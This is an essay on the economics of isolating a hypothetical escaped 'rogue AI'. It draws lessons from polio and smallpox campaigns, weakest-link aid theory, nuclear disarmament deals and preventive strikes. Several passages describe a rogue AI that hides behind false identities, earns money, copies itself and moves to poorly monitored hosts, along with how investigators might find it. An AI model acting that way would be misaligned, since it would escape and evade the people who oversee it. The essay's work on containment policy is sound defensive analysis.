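Lack of money can't be the main reason polio has survived. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported from the monitoring board's findings that by September 2025 the world had spent 22 billion dollars on the campaign over 37 years. That is many times the cost of ending smallpox, even after adjusting for inflation. The board concluded that the usual methods were giving diminishing returns.

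Funding has recently tightened, however. Al-Monitor's *Global leaders commit $1.9 billion to eradicate polio amid funding cuts* (2025) reported that the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, expected a 30 per cent budget cut in 2026 and was $1.7 billion short of what it needed up to 2029. New pledges at a meeting in Abu Dhabi that December reduced the gap to about $440 million.

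GPEI's *Investing in Humanity* (2025) lists pledges of 1.2 billion dollars from the Gates Foundation, 450 million from Rotary International, and about 270 million from five national governments combined. Pakistan alone accounted for more than half of the governments' total. Canada and Saudi Arabia had made pledges the year before, but the list still fits Sandler's argument that rich countries wait for someone else to help the poorer ones. In this case, a private foundation has provided much of the money.

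In Afghanistan the main obstacle is that the authorities in the south do not allow house-to-house vaccination campaigns. Going from house to house works best because families may not bring newborns and small children to a central site. Female vaccinators are important because many conservative households will not admit men from outside the family. WHO says the ban and the shortage of female vaccinators have helped make the south the main centre of transmission.

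In December 2026, health workers in at least four provinces told Rukhshana Media that the Taliban had barred women from the next vaccination drive and asked them to nominate male relatives as replacements. Rahmati (2026), in *Women Barred from Kabul Polio Vaccination Programme*, reported similar orders in Kabul.

In October, Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reported another explanation for the rise from Afghan health authorities, that refugees returning from Pakistan had brought the virus with them. Returning families probably have contributed, but Pakistan's own cases were falling at the time, and an imported virus spreads much less where vaccinators can reach every home.

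In Pakistan the government supports the campaign but cannot guarantee access everywhere. Eight of the year's ten polio cases were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border, and two were in Sindh, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). GPEI's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* (2026) calls southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa the country's longest-standing reservoir of the virus and urges more reliable access to children there. It also acknowledges the health workers and security personnel who have died in the campaign. The advisory group judged that methods in southern Afghanistan were not yet good enough for eradication.

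Past progress in Pakistan has also proved fragile, so low case counts do not always mean that a weak link has become stronger. Dawn reported the board's view that the low counts of 2021 to 2023 were probably a by-product of measures against Covid. The Independent Monitoring Board's *24th IMB Report* (2025) describes a resurgence in both countries in 2024, after the campaign had missed its 2023 deadline.

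The oral polio vaccine can itself cause outbreaks because it contains a weakened live virus, which can spread among unvaccinated people and regain the ability to paralyse. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) listed 64 vaccine-derived cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by early October 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025. Barrett had warned in a chapter of the Task Force's volume that the economics of polio eradication depended on whether countries could eventually stop vaccinating, and that stopping might prove technically impossible.

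### Unable, unwilling or not in control

Equipment and training help some of the parties that fall short much more than others.

| Position of the government | Example from disease campaigns | What equipment and training can do | Counterpart for a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, but lacks the means | Poor West African countries with smallpox | Solve most of the problem | A government with data centres but no investigators |
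| Unwilling to allow what the task requires | The Taliban's limits on women and on house-to-house visits | Little, until the policy changes | A government that shelters the AI |
| Willing, but not in control of all its territory | Pakistan in parts of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Something, where teams can work safely | A government facing a militia that runs its own servers |

Real cases do not always fit one row. Rukhshana Media also reported that tribal elders had suspended a drive in part of Paktika province for unclear reasons, so a national government's permission may not settle what happens in a district. A government may also claim to lack the means when it would rather not act. Offering to send investigators is one way to find out, because a government that lacks them has little reason to refuse, while a host that earns money from the AI has a reason to keep them out.

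The first row may well include the most countries. Heather Baser, in another chapter of the Task Force's volume, finds that most developing countries lack the capacity to carry out international agreements on global public goods. Helping them could leave an enforcer with far less to do, though it would not isolate a rogue AI by itself.

In the earlier case, 200 parties each refused with probability 0.95, and an enforcer had to stop 99 hosts in 100 for a 90 per cent chance of complete isolation. If nine tenths of the failures to refuse come from a lack of means, and outside help cures all of them, each party refuses with probability 0.995 and the average number of hosts falls from ten to one. The chance of complete isolation then rises to 37 per cent without an enforcer, and to 90 per cent with one that stops nine hosts in ten.

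But stopping nine in ten would be harder than before, because the remaining states would be hostile or would not control all of their territory.

### What help potential AI hosts would need

The parties that lack only capacity would include governments with uninspected data centres on their territory, small cloud companies that cannot tell who is really renting their machines, and universities whose computers an AI could hijack. None of them would want to keep a rogue AI, but they might not know they had one, or what to do about it.

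A government in this position would need a list of the sites on its territory with enough chips to run a large model, and staff who can work out who controls a suspicious account. It would also need a law that lets officials order a shutdown within hours, and someone with that authority on call at night. Companies would need affordable ways to check customers' identities and to keep records that an intruder can't erase. Hospitals and ports that depended on an AI system would need a fallback.

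Finding the AI would probably be the hardest part. A rogue AI that paid its bills under a false name would be more like polio than smallpox, because it would cause no visible symptoms at first. Investigators would have to look for indirect signs, as health workers do when they test sewage for polio. Electricity use can show that a building contains many busy chips, but not whose program is running on them. Checking the accounts and the software would require skilled investigators, who are scarcer than electricity meters.

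Several governments could follow the example of the smallpox campaign's search teams and share a team of specialists, which would be cheaper than building a full investigative unit in every country. The specialists would work remotely or travel to a suspected site at the host government's invitation. Each government would still need its own legal powers and a few trained people to receive warnings and act on them. Some governments would worry that foreign specialists were there to spy on their companies, so the team might need members from countries those governments trusted.

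Donors would also have to be careful about giving powerful chips along with training, because a country that had them would have more to offer a rogue AI if its controls later lapsed. Money for investigators and record-keeping carries much less of this risk.

The running costs are a larger difficulty. Smallpox eradication was a bargain partly because countries could stop vaccinating once they had finished. AI has no such end point, since another system could escape after the first had been shut down. In the invented example with α at 0.5, the last country was willing to pay 5 once to avoid losing 3 every year. If it had to pay 5 every year, it would refuse. On those figures, the whole world would be slightly better off living with the disease. A rogue AI could do far more damage than the disease in this example, and standing controls might cost less each year than they did to set up, but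 donors could not promise an end to the expense.

They could offer a benefit in ordinary times. Staff who can trace a rogue AI's accounts can also trace fraud and stolen computing time. A government that wants those results for itself has a reason to keep the unit running after foreign funding stops, even if it thinks an AI escape is unlikely.

### Why the help has to come first

Most of the benefit of such a campaign would come at the end. Suppose that 60 governments lack the capacity to find a rogue AI and that donors equip six of them a year. Suppose that an equipped government always finds the AI, while an unequipped one has a 1 in 2 chance. After nine years, six governments are still unequipped, and the chance that none of them becomes an unwitting host is 1 in 64. That chance rises to 1 in 2 when one government is left, and the risk from this cause disappears only when all 60 are equipped.

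Vaccination brings benefits sooner than help against a rogue AI would. A child vaccinated in the first year of a campaign is protected from that year on, even if the world never reaches eradication. Partial progress against a rogue AI would have some value too, since fewer hosts would mean fewer copies, but the AI, unlike a virus, could look for places that help had not yet reached and move there.

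Governments could not count on catching up after an escape. They would have to pass laws, recruit people and train them while the AI was earning money and copying itself. The smallpox campaign had almost eleven years, and the virus did not become more capable during that time. Better algorithms keep lowering the number of chips a training run needs, so many sites too small to matter at the start of a campaign would matter before it ended.

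The order in which countries get help would also matter. Both disease campaigns made progress first where it was easiest, which left the hardest places for last (the Horn of Africa for smallpox, Afghanistan and Pakistan for polio). Because an escape could interrupt a campaign against rogue AI at any point, donors would do better to start with the poorly monitored countries that have the most chips, even if others were easier to help.

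## When can payments win over a reluctant party?

A side payment might win over a government that could look for a rogue AI but would rather spend the money elsewhere, or one that profits from the AI. Most of the economic theory concerns the easier case, in which the reluctant party wants the AI gone but is too poor to do much about it.

### Why a rich party might pay a poor one

Under the weakest-link rule, a rich country that has already matched its poorest neighbour's effort gets no extra protection from spending more at home. To get more, it has to raise the neighbour's effort. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) quotes the economist Simon Vicary's 1990 remark that gifts for this purpose can "involve no altruism on the part of donors".

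*International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) shows that selfish donors have less reason to give under the other rules. If efforts add up and both countries are equally efficient, a gift changes nothing, because the recipient raises its contribution by the amount of the gift and the donor cuts its own by the same amount. Under the best-shot rule, the donor does better to spend the money on its own effort. So a state strong enough to isolate a rogue AI by itself would have little selfish reason to pay for anyone else's investigators.

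Lei and colleagues' model shows how poor the neighbour has to be. Two countries with the same preferences have a total wealth of w. Each country's utility is proportional to c^(1−a) × G^a, where c is what it spends on itself, G is the protection both receive under the weakest-link rule, and a (between 0 and 1) is the weight it places on that protection. Each country wants to spend a fraction a of its wealth on protection, as long as the other spends the same amount. The poorer country therefore sets the level for both.

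Suppose the rich country gives the poor one enough to bring its wealth up to y. The poor country then contributes ay. The rich country has w − y left, matches the contribution, and keeps w − (1 + a)y for itself. Each extra unit of wealth in the poor country thus costs the rich one 1 + a, made up of the gift and the matching contribution. The rich country does best by choosing:

y = aw/(1 + a)

The rich country gives money to the poor one only if the poor country's share of total wealth is below a/(1 + a), where a measures how much countries care about protection. If a is 2/3, the threshold is 40 per cent. If a is only 0.01, it is about 1 per cent, so countries that care little about protection will give only to very poor ones.

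The donor must also choose between cash and in-kind aid, meaning goods or services that go directly into the recipient's effort. Vicary and Todd Sandler found in 2002 that cash can leave both countries better off if they are equally efficient. In some cases, though, the theory predicts the same result from cash and in-kind aid. Lei and colleagues chose their numbers from those cases to test whether real people would behave as predicted.

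### Cash or equipment?

In the experiment, 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand played 30 rounds in fixed pairs. Each pair had 10 "francs" a round. The rich player started with 6.25 and the poor one with 3.75 under mild inequality, or 8.25 and 1.75 under strong inequality. In each round, the players could first make unconditional gifts to each other. Some pairs could give only cash, others could give only in kind, by paying into the other player's public project, and 40 of the students could choose either form. Each player then divided what was left between their own project and private spending, and the smaller project set the protection for both.

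The weight a was 2/3, so the poor player was below the 40 per cent threshold in both versions. Because players could give only whole francs, the best gift was 1 franc under mild inequality and 3 under strong inequality. Either gift should have produced a protection level of 3. The table gives averages for rounds 11 to 30, after the players had time to learn. The rows on play without gifts and on the rich player's gain follow from the payoffs the students faced.

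| | Mild inequality | Strong inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Best stable protection without gifts | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted protection with gifts | 3 | 3 |
| Average protection with cash gifts | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| Average protection with in-kind gifts | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Average protection when donors could choose | 2.36 | 2.89 |
| Rich player's predicted payoff without and with gifts | 25 and 27 | 19 and 27 |

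Gifts helped much more under strong inequality, where they raised protection from a likely level of 1 to well above 2. Under mild inequality, in-kind gifts achieved little more than the players could have managed without gifts.

Protection fell short of 3 everywhere, but little of the shortfall came from rich players giving too little. They gave about 0.9 francs on average when the best gift was 1, and 2.7 or 2.8 when it was 3. Under mild inequality, poor coordination was the bigger problem. With in-kind aid, both players paid for the poor player's project, and they often wasted money by failing to make the two projects the same size. Cash reduced this waste by about a third of a franc per round, after controlling for gift size.

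Under strong inequality, the poor player had so little that the rich player had to pay for the poor player's entire project, which left less room for a mismatch. Cash was now the problem, because recipients spent some of it on themselves. Their private spending was about a third of a franc higher than with in-kind aid.

Donors who could choose the form of their gifts mostly gave in kind, in 212 of 279 gifts under mild inequality and 264 of 298 under strong inequality. Under mild inequality this was usually a mistake. Lei and colleagues suggest that donors liked controlling how recipients used the aid.

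A donor dealing with rogue AI might therefore give money to governments that could nearly afford their own investigators and software, and send investigators and software to the poorest governments, much as donors sent vaccine and advisers during the smallpox campaign. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, since students playing for about 20 New Zealand dollars may not act like finance ministries. More importantly, every recipient in it valued protection as much as the donor did.

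An unconditional gift does not win over a profitable host. In the earlier example, successful isolation was worth 3 to a party and doing its share cost 10. If that party receives an unconditional gift of 8, it ends up with 8 by refusing and only 1 by cooperating, so it still refuses. If the donor pays the 8 only in return for cooperation, the party gets 1 by cooperating and nothing by refusing.

Payments to a profitable host therefore have to be conditional, and conditions are hard to enforce. Jayaraman and Kanbur point out that the donor needs a contract with penalties for breaking it. They also note the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which a donor that cares about the recipient is unwilling to cut off aid. The history of nuclear weapons includes several conditional bargains with governments that had something dangerous to sell.

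### The Soviet arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had sponsored a law that let the Defense Department spend up to 400 million dollars to help the Soviet Union and its successors secure and destroy weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. By November 1997, Congress had allocated 1.6 billion dollars to help the four countries dismantle nuclear weapons, according to *DoD Helps Create Nuclear-Free Nations* (1997). NTI, a nonproliferation organisation, puts the total for the former Soviet states at about 4 billion dollars by 2001, counting programmes run by four American departments.

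Belarus, which had 81 single-warhead missiles, settled quickly. Kazakhstan sided with Ukraine for a few months in early 1992, then returned to its original preference for giving up the weapons. Ukraine was the difficult case. Pifer (2011), a former American diplomat, recounts in *The Trilateral Process* that Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined.

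Ukraine wanted security assurances, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling missiles and bombers, and a say in the process. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed a deal that partly met each demand. The United States promised at least 175 million dollars for dismantling. Russia promised reactor fuel to match the uranium in the strategic warheads. It also privately agreed to write off some of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the uranium in smaller, tactical weapons that had left Ukraine in 1992.

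The negotiators also arranged the exchange so that neither side had to trust the other much. Over the first ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium while Ukraine sent back at least 200 warheads. Russia could not easily afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The last warhead left Ukraine by 1 June 1996, and in 2001 Ukraine eliminated the last of its missile silos covered by the treaty.

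This record is impressive, but Ukraine had limited use for what it was selling. Shortly after independence, Ukrainian officials and missile officers spent a day working out what keeping a nuclear force would involve. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years, and many were due to expire before the end of the decade. Ukraine had no test site, and building the infrastructure it needed would probably cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Keeping the weapons would also damage relations with the West. These drawbacks are part of the reason a fairly modest payment was enough.

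The security assurances fared much worse than the money and fuel. During the negotiations, American officials stated on the record that the word for "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts meant only the weaker English word "assurance". Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine those assurances in the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. According to the ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 47*, Robert Einhorn, a former American nonproliferation official, said that countries would be less likely in future to accept weak assurances in exchange for nuclear weapons.

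### North Korea and Libya

North Korea made a less final concession than Ukraine did. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger reactors, and let international inspectors monitor the sites. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and organised a consortium to build two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target completion date of 2003. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' cost of more than 4 billion dollars.

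The freeze held for eight years, during which Yongbyon produced no new plutonium. The United States spent roughly 400 million dollars, mostly on oil. But the reactors fell years behind schedule, and workers didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. Two months later, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it had a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium stopped the oil shipments and never finished the reactors. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

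Whether this was a failure depends on what would have happened without the deal. Eight years without new plutonium was probably worth 400 million dollars, since the larger reactors could have supplied material for dozens of bombs a year. But North Korea had kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage, and it could extract plutonium from them as soon as the inspectors left. Ukraine's deal was harder to reverse, because its warheads were already in Russia by the time anyone might have regretted it.

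Libya's bargain was different again, because very little money went to Libya. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American and British officials flew out about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents the following month, including designs for a nuclear weapon, and a ship took most of the rest in March. The reward was mainly an end to isolation. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya had agreed to pay up to 2.7 billion dollars to the families of those killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Sanctions and the fear of attack also helped bring about the deal, so payment alone does not explain it.

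Libya delivered nearly everything, although the government that replaced Gaddafi's declared a hidden stock of chemical weapons in 2011. That year, NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him in October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it.

Neither case proves that disarming was a mistake. Libya was years away from a working bomb in 2003, and Ukraine would have had to take full control of its missiles and then maintain them. But governments considering a similar bargain will look at what happened to both countries, whatever the reasons. They can see that the buyers delivered fuel, money and trade more reliably than they kept promises about how they would behave once the seller had given up its leverage.

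A state giving up a rogue AI would usually lose income rather than a deterrent, so it would have less to fear, unless the AI also ran its defences. It might still fear punishment for having hosted the AI. A payer could reduce that fear by placing most of the money with a third country before the handover and by passing any legal amnesty in advance.

Checking what the host had handed over would be harder than with warheads, because a government could publicly surrender a data centre and keep a copy of the AI on a portable drive. The payer might do better to ask for the chips as well. It could also spread the payments over many years and stop them if the AI reappeared.

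### Holdouts that raise their price

Ukraine's government did not publicise its finding that a nuclear force would be hard to maintain. Pifer suggests that admitting this might have weakened its bargaining position. American officials unintentionally strengthened that position, because their early preoccupation with the warheads may have convinced some Ukrainians that the weapons were a valuable bargaining chip. Russia refused to announce the debt write-off for fear that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

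The weakest-link rule makes this problem worse. Suppose ten governments are hosting a rogue AI, and each would give it up for anything over 7. Complete isolation is worth 200 to the payer, and paying each government 8 would cost only 80. But the first nine deals are worthless without the tenth, so if the payer buys the governments out one at a time, the last can demand almost 200. The total would then be more than isolation is worth. Every host would like to be last, so none wants to settle first.

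One defence is to offer all ten the same price and pay nothing until all have signed. The payer would then never pay more than 20 each. But it would have to be willing to walk away, and a host may doubt that it would while the AI was spreading.

Holdouts lose most of their power if the AI needs several hosts at once. If it needs three, the payer has to buy out only eight of the ten, and a government that asks for 50 can lose the deal to one that asks for 8. This would not help against an AI that can survive on a few machines.

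Penalties can also lower the price. If a host expects to lose 5 by refusing, it will settle for just over 2 instead of just over 7. Ukraine's president had second thoughts two days before the 1994 signing, but went ahead with the deal after President Clinton warned that backing out risked major damage to relations with the United States.

### Payments that reward the threat

Critics of the Agreed Framework argued that it would encourage other states to break the rules, because it rewarded North Korea for doing so with free oil, while states that had never tried to build a bomb received none. If governments learn that hosting a rogue AI leads to an offer of money, some may let one in for that reason or be slow to look for one.

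The Soviet case avoided most of this danger because Ukraine had inherited its weapons, and no other country could expect to inherit an arsenal and sell it. Much of the payment also covered real costs, such as cutting up missiles, or replaced something of known value. A government that is paid only what dismantling costs has no reason to build something just to get the payment.

Payers could compensate only those AI hosts that report a rogue AI promptly. Britain does something like this in outbreaks of bird flu. It pays poultry farmers for healthy birds that officials cull, but not for birds that are already sick or dead, so a farmer who suspects an infection has a reason to call the vet at once. A cloud company or government that reported a rogue AI within days could recover the cost of the machines it had to shut down and the business it lost, while one that had sheltered the AI for a year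 would get nothing.

This would work well for unwitting hosts, but it rules out buying off deliberate ones, whose refusal does the most damage. In an emergency, a payer might reasonably pay a determined host anyway, knowing this would encourage the next one. It could weaken that incentive by also rewarding states that had never hosted an AI, but this is expensive. Paying 8 to each of ten hosts costs 80, while paying 8 to each of 200 states costs 1,600.

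### Recipients that keep the problem alive

Payments can also give a government a reason not to eliminate the threat it is paid to fight, a form of moral hazard. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) makes this argument about American aid to countries with terrorist groups on their soil. If the aid will end once the terrorists are gone, the government has little incentive to get rid of them. Data on terrorism from 1997 to 2006 supported the paper's model.

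The same could happen with AI. Suppose a donor pays a government 2 a year to hunt for copies of a rogue AI, and stops once the government has found them all. If the government discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, payments that continue indefinitely are worth 40 to it today. It will complete the search only if being rid of the AI is worth more than 40, and in the earlier example isolation was worth 3.

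The results of security aid vary widely between recipients. Political Violence at Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) contrasts Indonesia, whose government had virtually eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism from its territory, with Yemen, where al-Qaeda's local branch then controlled nearly all of the southern half of the country.

Aid can be worth giving even if the recipient never eliminates the threat. Bapat's model also predicts that military aid discourages governments from making deals with terrorists, which helps keep the terrorists out of power. Azam and Thelen (2013), in *The Geo-Politics of Foreign Aid and Transnational Terrorism*, review their earlier findings that aid effectively limits the number of transnational attacks coming from recipient countries. A government paid to fight a rogue AI might likewise leave a few copies running but refuse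 to make a deal with it, at least until the AI offered more than the donor did.

The donor could instead pay the government 2 a year for as long as inspectors found no rogue AI. The government would then lose money by leaving one alive. The payments would have no end date, but the risk of another escape would also be ongoing. The scheme depends on inspectors who can find a hidden AI, since a government that expected them to miss it could collect from both the donor and the AI.

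Donors, too, may use payments in ways that leave everyone less safe. In *Counterterrorism Policy*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2020) model a rich country and a poor one that both suffer attacks by terrorists based in the poor one. The two countries' efforts against the terrorists add together. The rich country can subsidise the poor country's effort and tax its own, in effect making its own agencies do less.

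If both countries are already active, the subsidy by itself just shifts effort from one to the other, because the rich country cuts back by as much as the poor one adds. The tax makes the rich country cut back further, and the poor country makes up only part of the difference. Total effort falls and terrorism rises, but the rich country can still be better off because it saves so much money. If the rich country was doing nothing before the subsidy, the subsidy raises total effort.

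A rich state's refusal to host an AI cannot replace a poor state's, so this kind of substitution could not affect the refusal. It could affect the search for copies, because investigators in one country can often do the work of those in another. A rich government might pay for twenty investigators abroad and dismiss thirty at home. The recipients could guard against this by insisting that the agreement also fix how many investigators the donor keeps.

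## How well has force by a dominant state stopped nuclear proliferation?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the closest precedent for an enforcer that would isolate a rogue AI, because it is the longest-running attempt to make almost every country refrain from something dangerous, with strong states backing the rule. Libya, for example, gave up its weapons programmes partly because it feared attack, and only a few countries could have credibly threatened one.

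### A rule for everyone, enforced by a few

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get one and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and keep the right to civilian nuclear power. Any member can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

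Stopping the supply of nuclear technology is a weakest-link problem, because a country that cannot build a bomb alone may need only one willing seller. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea in turn helped Syria build a reactor.

The spread of nuclear weapons themselves is closer to a weaker-link problem, because one new nuclear state makes others less safe without eliminating their protection. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but as of 2026 only nine do. Force isn't the main reason the number has stayed this low, since many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's weapons.

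The IAEA can't force states to comply. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but the five recognised nuclear states each have a veto there. Enforcement has therefore been left to whichever state was strong enough and worried enough to act, usually the United States or Israel. This is why Arce and Sandler could class preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as a better-shot problem.

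Some of the most effective enforcement involved no bombing. In the 1970s the United States got South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work towards a bomb by threatening to withdraw its protection and nuclear cooperation. This worked because both relied on the United States for their defence. The United States could not threaten to withdraw protection from governments that already regarded it as an enemy, because it wasn't protecting them.

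### What sixteen attacks achieved

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, summarise what they learned from compiling a list of states' attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941. They analyse the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, and count an attack as successful if it delayed the target's ability to build a bomb, which is a much lower bar than ending the programme.

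Israel carried out the only two peacetime attacks, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann and Kreps found some evidence that these caused a modest delay. The wartime attacks were less effective because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Two peacetime cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the details of each matter more than the average.

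Destroying even a single known target could take several attempts. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the Allied campaign against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. Hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. When Germany tried to move the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers badly damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but left others untouched, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

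States have also planned attacks and then held back. The table gives five of the cases Fuhrmann describes, with what the target did afterwards.

| When | Who considered attacking | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | First test in 1964 |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | An undeclared arsenal |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Six bombs, later dismantled |
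| 1982 to 1987 | India | Pakistan | Tests in 1998 |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | First test in 2006 |

All five targets got the bomb, while Iraq and Syria never did. This comparison isn't a fair test of striking, because Israel could destroy the main facility in Iraq or Syria with one raid, and neither country could do much in return. China and North Korea were much more dangerous to attack, and Fuhrmann reports that the United States held back partly because of the likely military consequences.

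The evidence is somewhat mixed on how much such costs matter. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not generally deter attackers, and that how threatened they felt mattered more. Yet Indian officials held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because they feared international condemnation. Both findings can be true, since a state that feels threatened enough will accept costs that would stop a less frightened one.

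The threat an enforcer feels also depends on who is building the bomb. Up to 2007, attackers usually had a history of violent conflict with the target, and every target without nuclear weapons was undemocratic. Israel left Algeria's reactors alone, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. The United States would not have bombed Britain in the early 1950s. Enforcement has therefore depended more on the threat to the enforcer than on whether the target broke a rule. An enforcer might likewise leave a friendly host of a rogue AI unpunished.

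### Attacking on suspicion

An enforcer risks attacking a programme that would never have produced a bomb if it acts early, and finding that the other state already has one if it waits. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this choice. One state invests in a nuclear programme, and another, the preventer, gets only occasional news of its progress.

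The programme has two stages. In each period it has a probability ε of reaching the second stage, and once there it has a probability λ of producing a bomb. In the version of the model described here, the preventer attacks at once if it learns that the programme has reached the second stage. If it learns that the programme is still in the first, its suspicion falls back to zero, but if it learns nothing, its decision is harder.

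Bas and Coe derive how suspicion grows. If i periods pass without news and no bomb has appeared, the probability that the programme is in its second stage is:

εS/(1 + εS), where S = α + α² + … + αⁱ and α = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε)

In an invented example, a programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of reaching the second stage. Once there, it has a 20 per cent chance each year of producing a bomb, or 10 per cent with sabotage. The table shows the preventer's suspicion in both cases.

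| Years without news | Suspicion without sabotage | Suspicion with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 9% |
| 3 | 19% | 23% |
| 7 | 31% | 41% |
| 20 | 42% | 67% |
| Limit | 44% | 100% |

Without sabotage, suspicion levels off because a programme that had been in the second stage for a long time would probably have produced a bomb already.

Suppose the preventer attacks once its suspicion passes 30 per cent. If it learns nothing new, it will attack after seven years, and the chance that the programme is still in its first stage will be 69 per cent. A bomb also has a 31 per cent chance of appearing before then. The same sensible rule can therefore lead either to a war over a programme that was not close to success or to a bomb that surprises everyone.

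Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of Bas and Coe's article, warns that better means of attack, better intelligence and sabotage could encourage some states to seek a bomb. The article's model suggests a reason. In it, a state that might seek a bomb and a state trying to prevent this (the preventer) divide something they both want, and the preventer offers only enough to avoid a war. Let p be the share the preventer would expect to win in a war before the other state has a bomb, q the share it would expect to win in a war afterwards, and c the other state's cost of fighting. The other state then gets less than 1 − p − c in each period before it has a bomb, and 1 − q − c in each period afterwards.

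If p is 0.7, q is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the other state gets less than 0.2 without a bomb and 0.4 with one. Suppose better aircraft raise p to 0.8 but make no difference once the other state has a bomb. It now gets less than 0.1 without one and still gets 0.4 with one, so it has more to gain from building a bomb.

When an attack has fewer downsides for the preventer, mistaken attacks can also become more likely. A preventer that attacks at 15 per cent suspicion instead of 30 will do so after three years without news, when there is still an 81 per cent chance that the programme is in its first stage. Sabotage delays the bomb, but it also keeps the programme in its second stage for longer, so a lack of news gives the preventer more reason to suspect it has reached that stage. In the original example, a preventer that attacks at 50 per cent suspicion would never do so on silence alone. With sabotage,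 it would attack after 11 years, unless the slower programme also made it more willing to wait.

In the model, a preventer without a deal waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. But Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the attacks that delayed a nuclear program came much earlier, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. Governments may therefore be most willing to strike late, when an attack is least likely to delay a program.

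### Iraq in 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built reactor at Osiraq, near Baghdad, in under two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had set back Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. On this view, the raid is why Iraq had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the raid on Osiraq did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear program. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of how much it could have produced varied widely, and even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

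| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |

The Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, putting the likeliest time for one warhead at 10 to 30 years.

All these figures assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq. Reiter thinks inspectors or French technicians probably would have noticed plutonium production, because making enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, and French technicians were at the reactor every day. France could then have cut off the fuel. Critics including Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought Iraq could work between inspections and use wartime blackouts to defeat the cameras. Reiter replies that the extra fuel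 consumption would have exposed Iraq.

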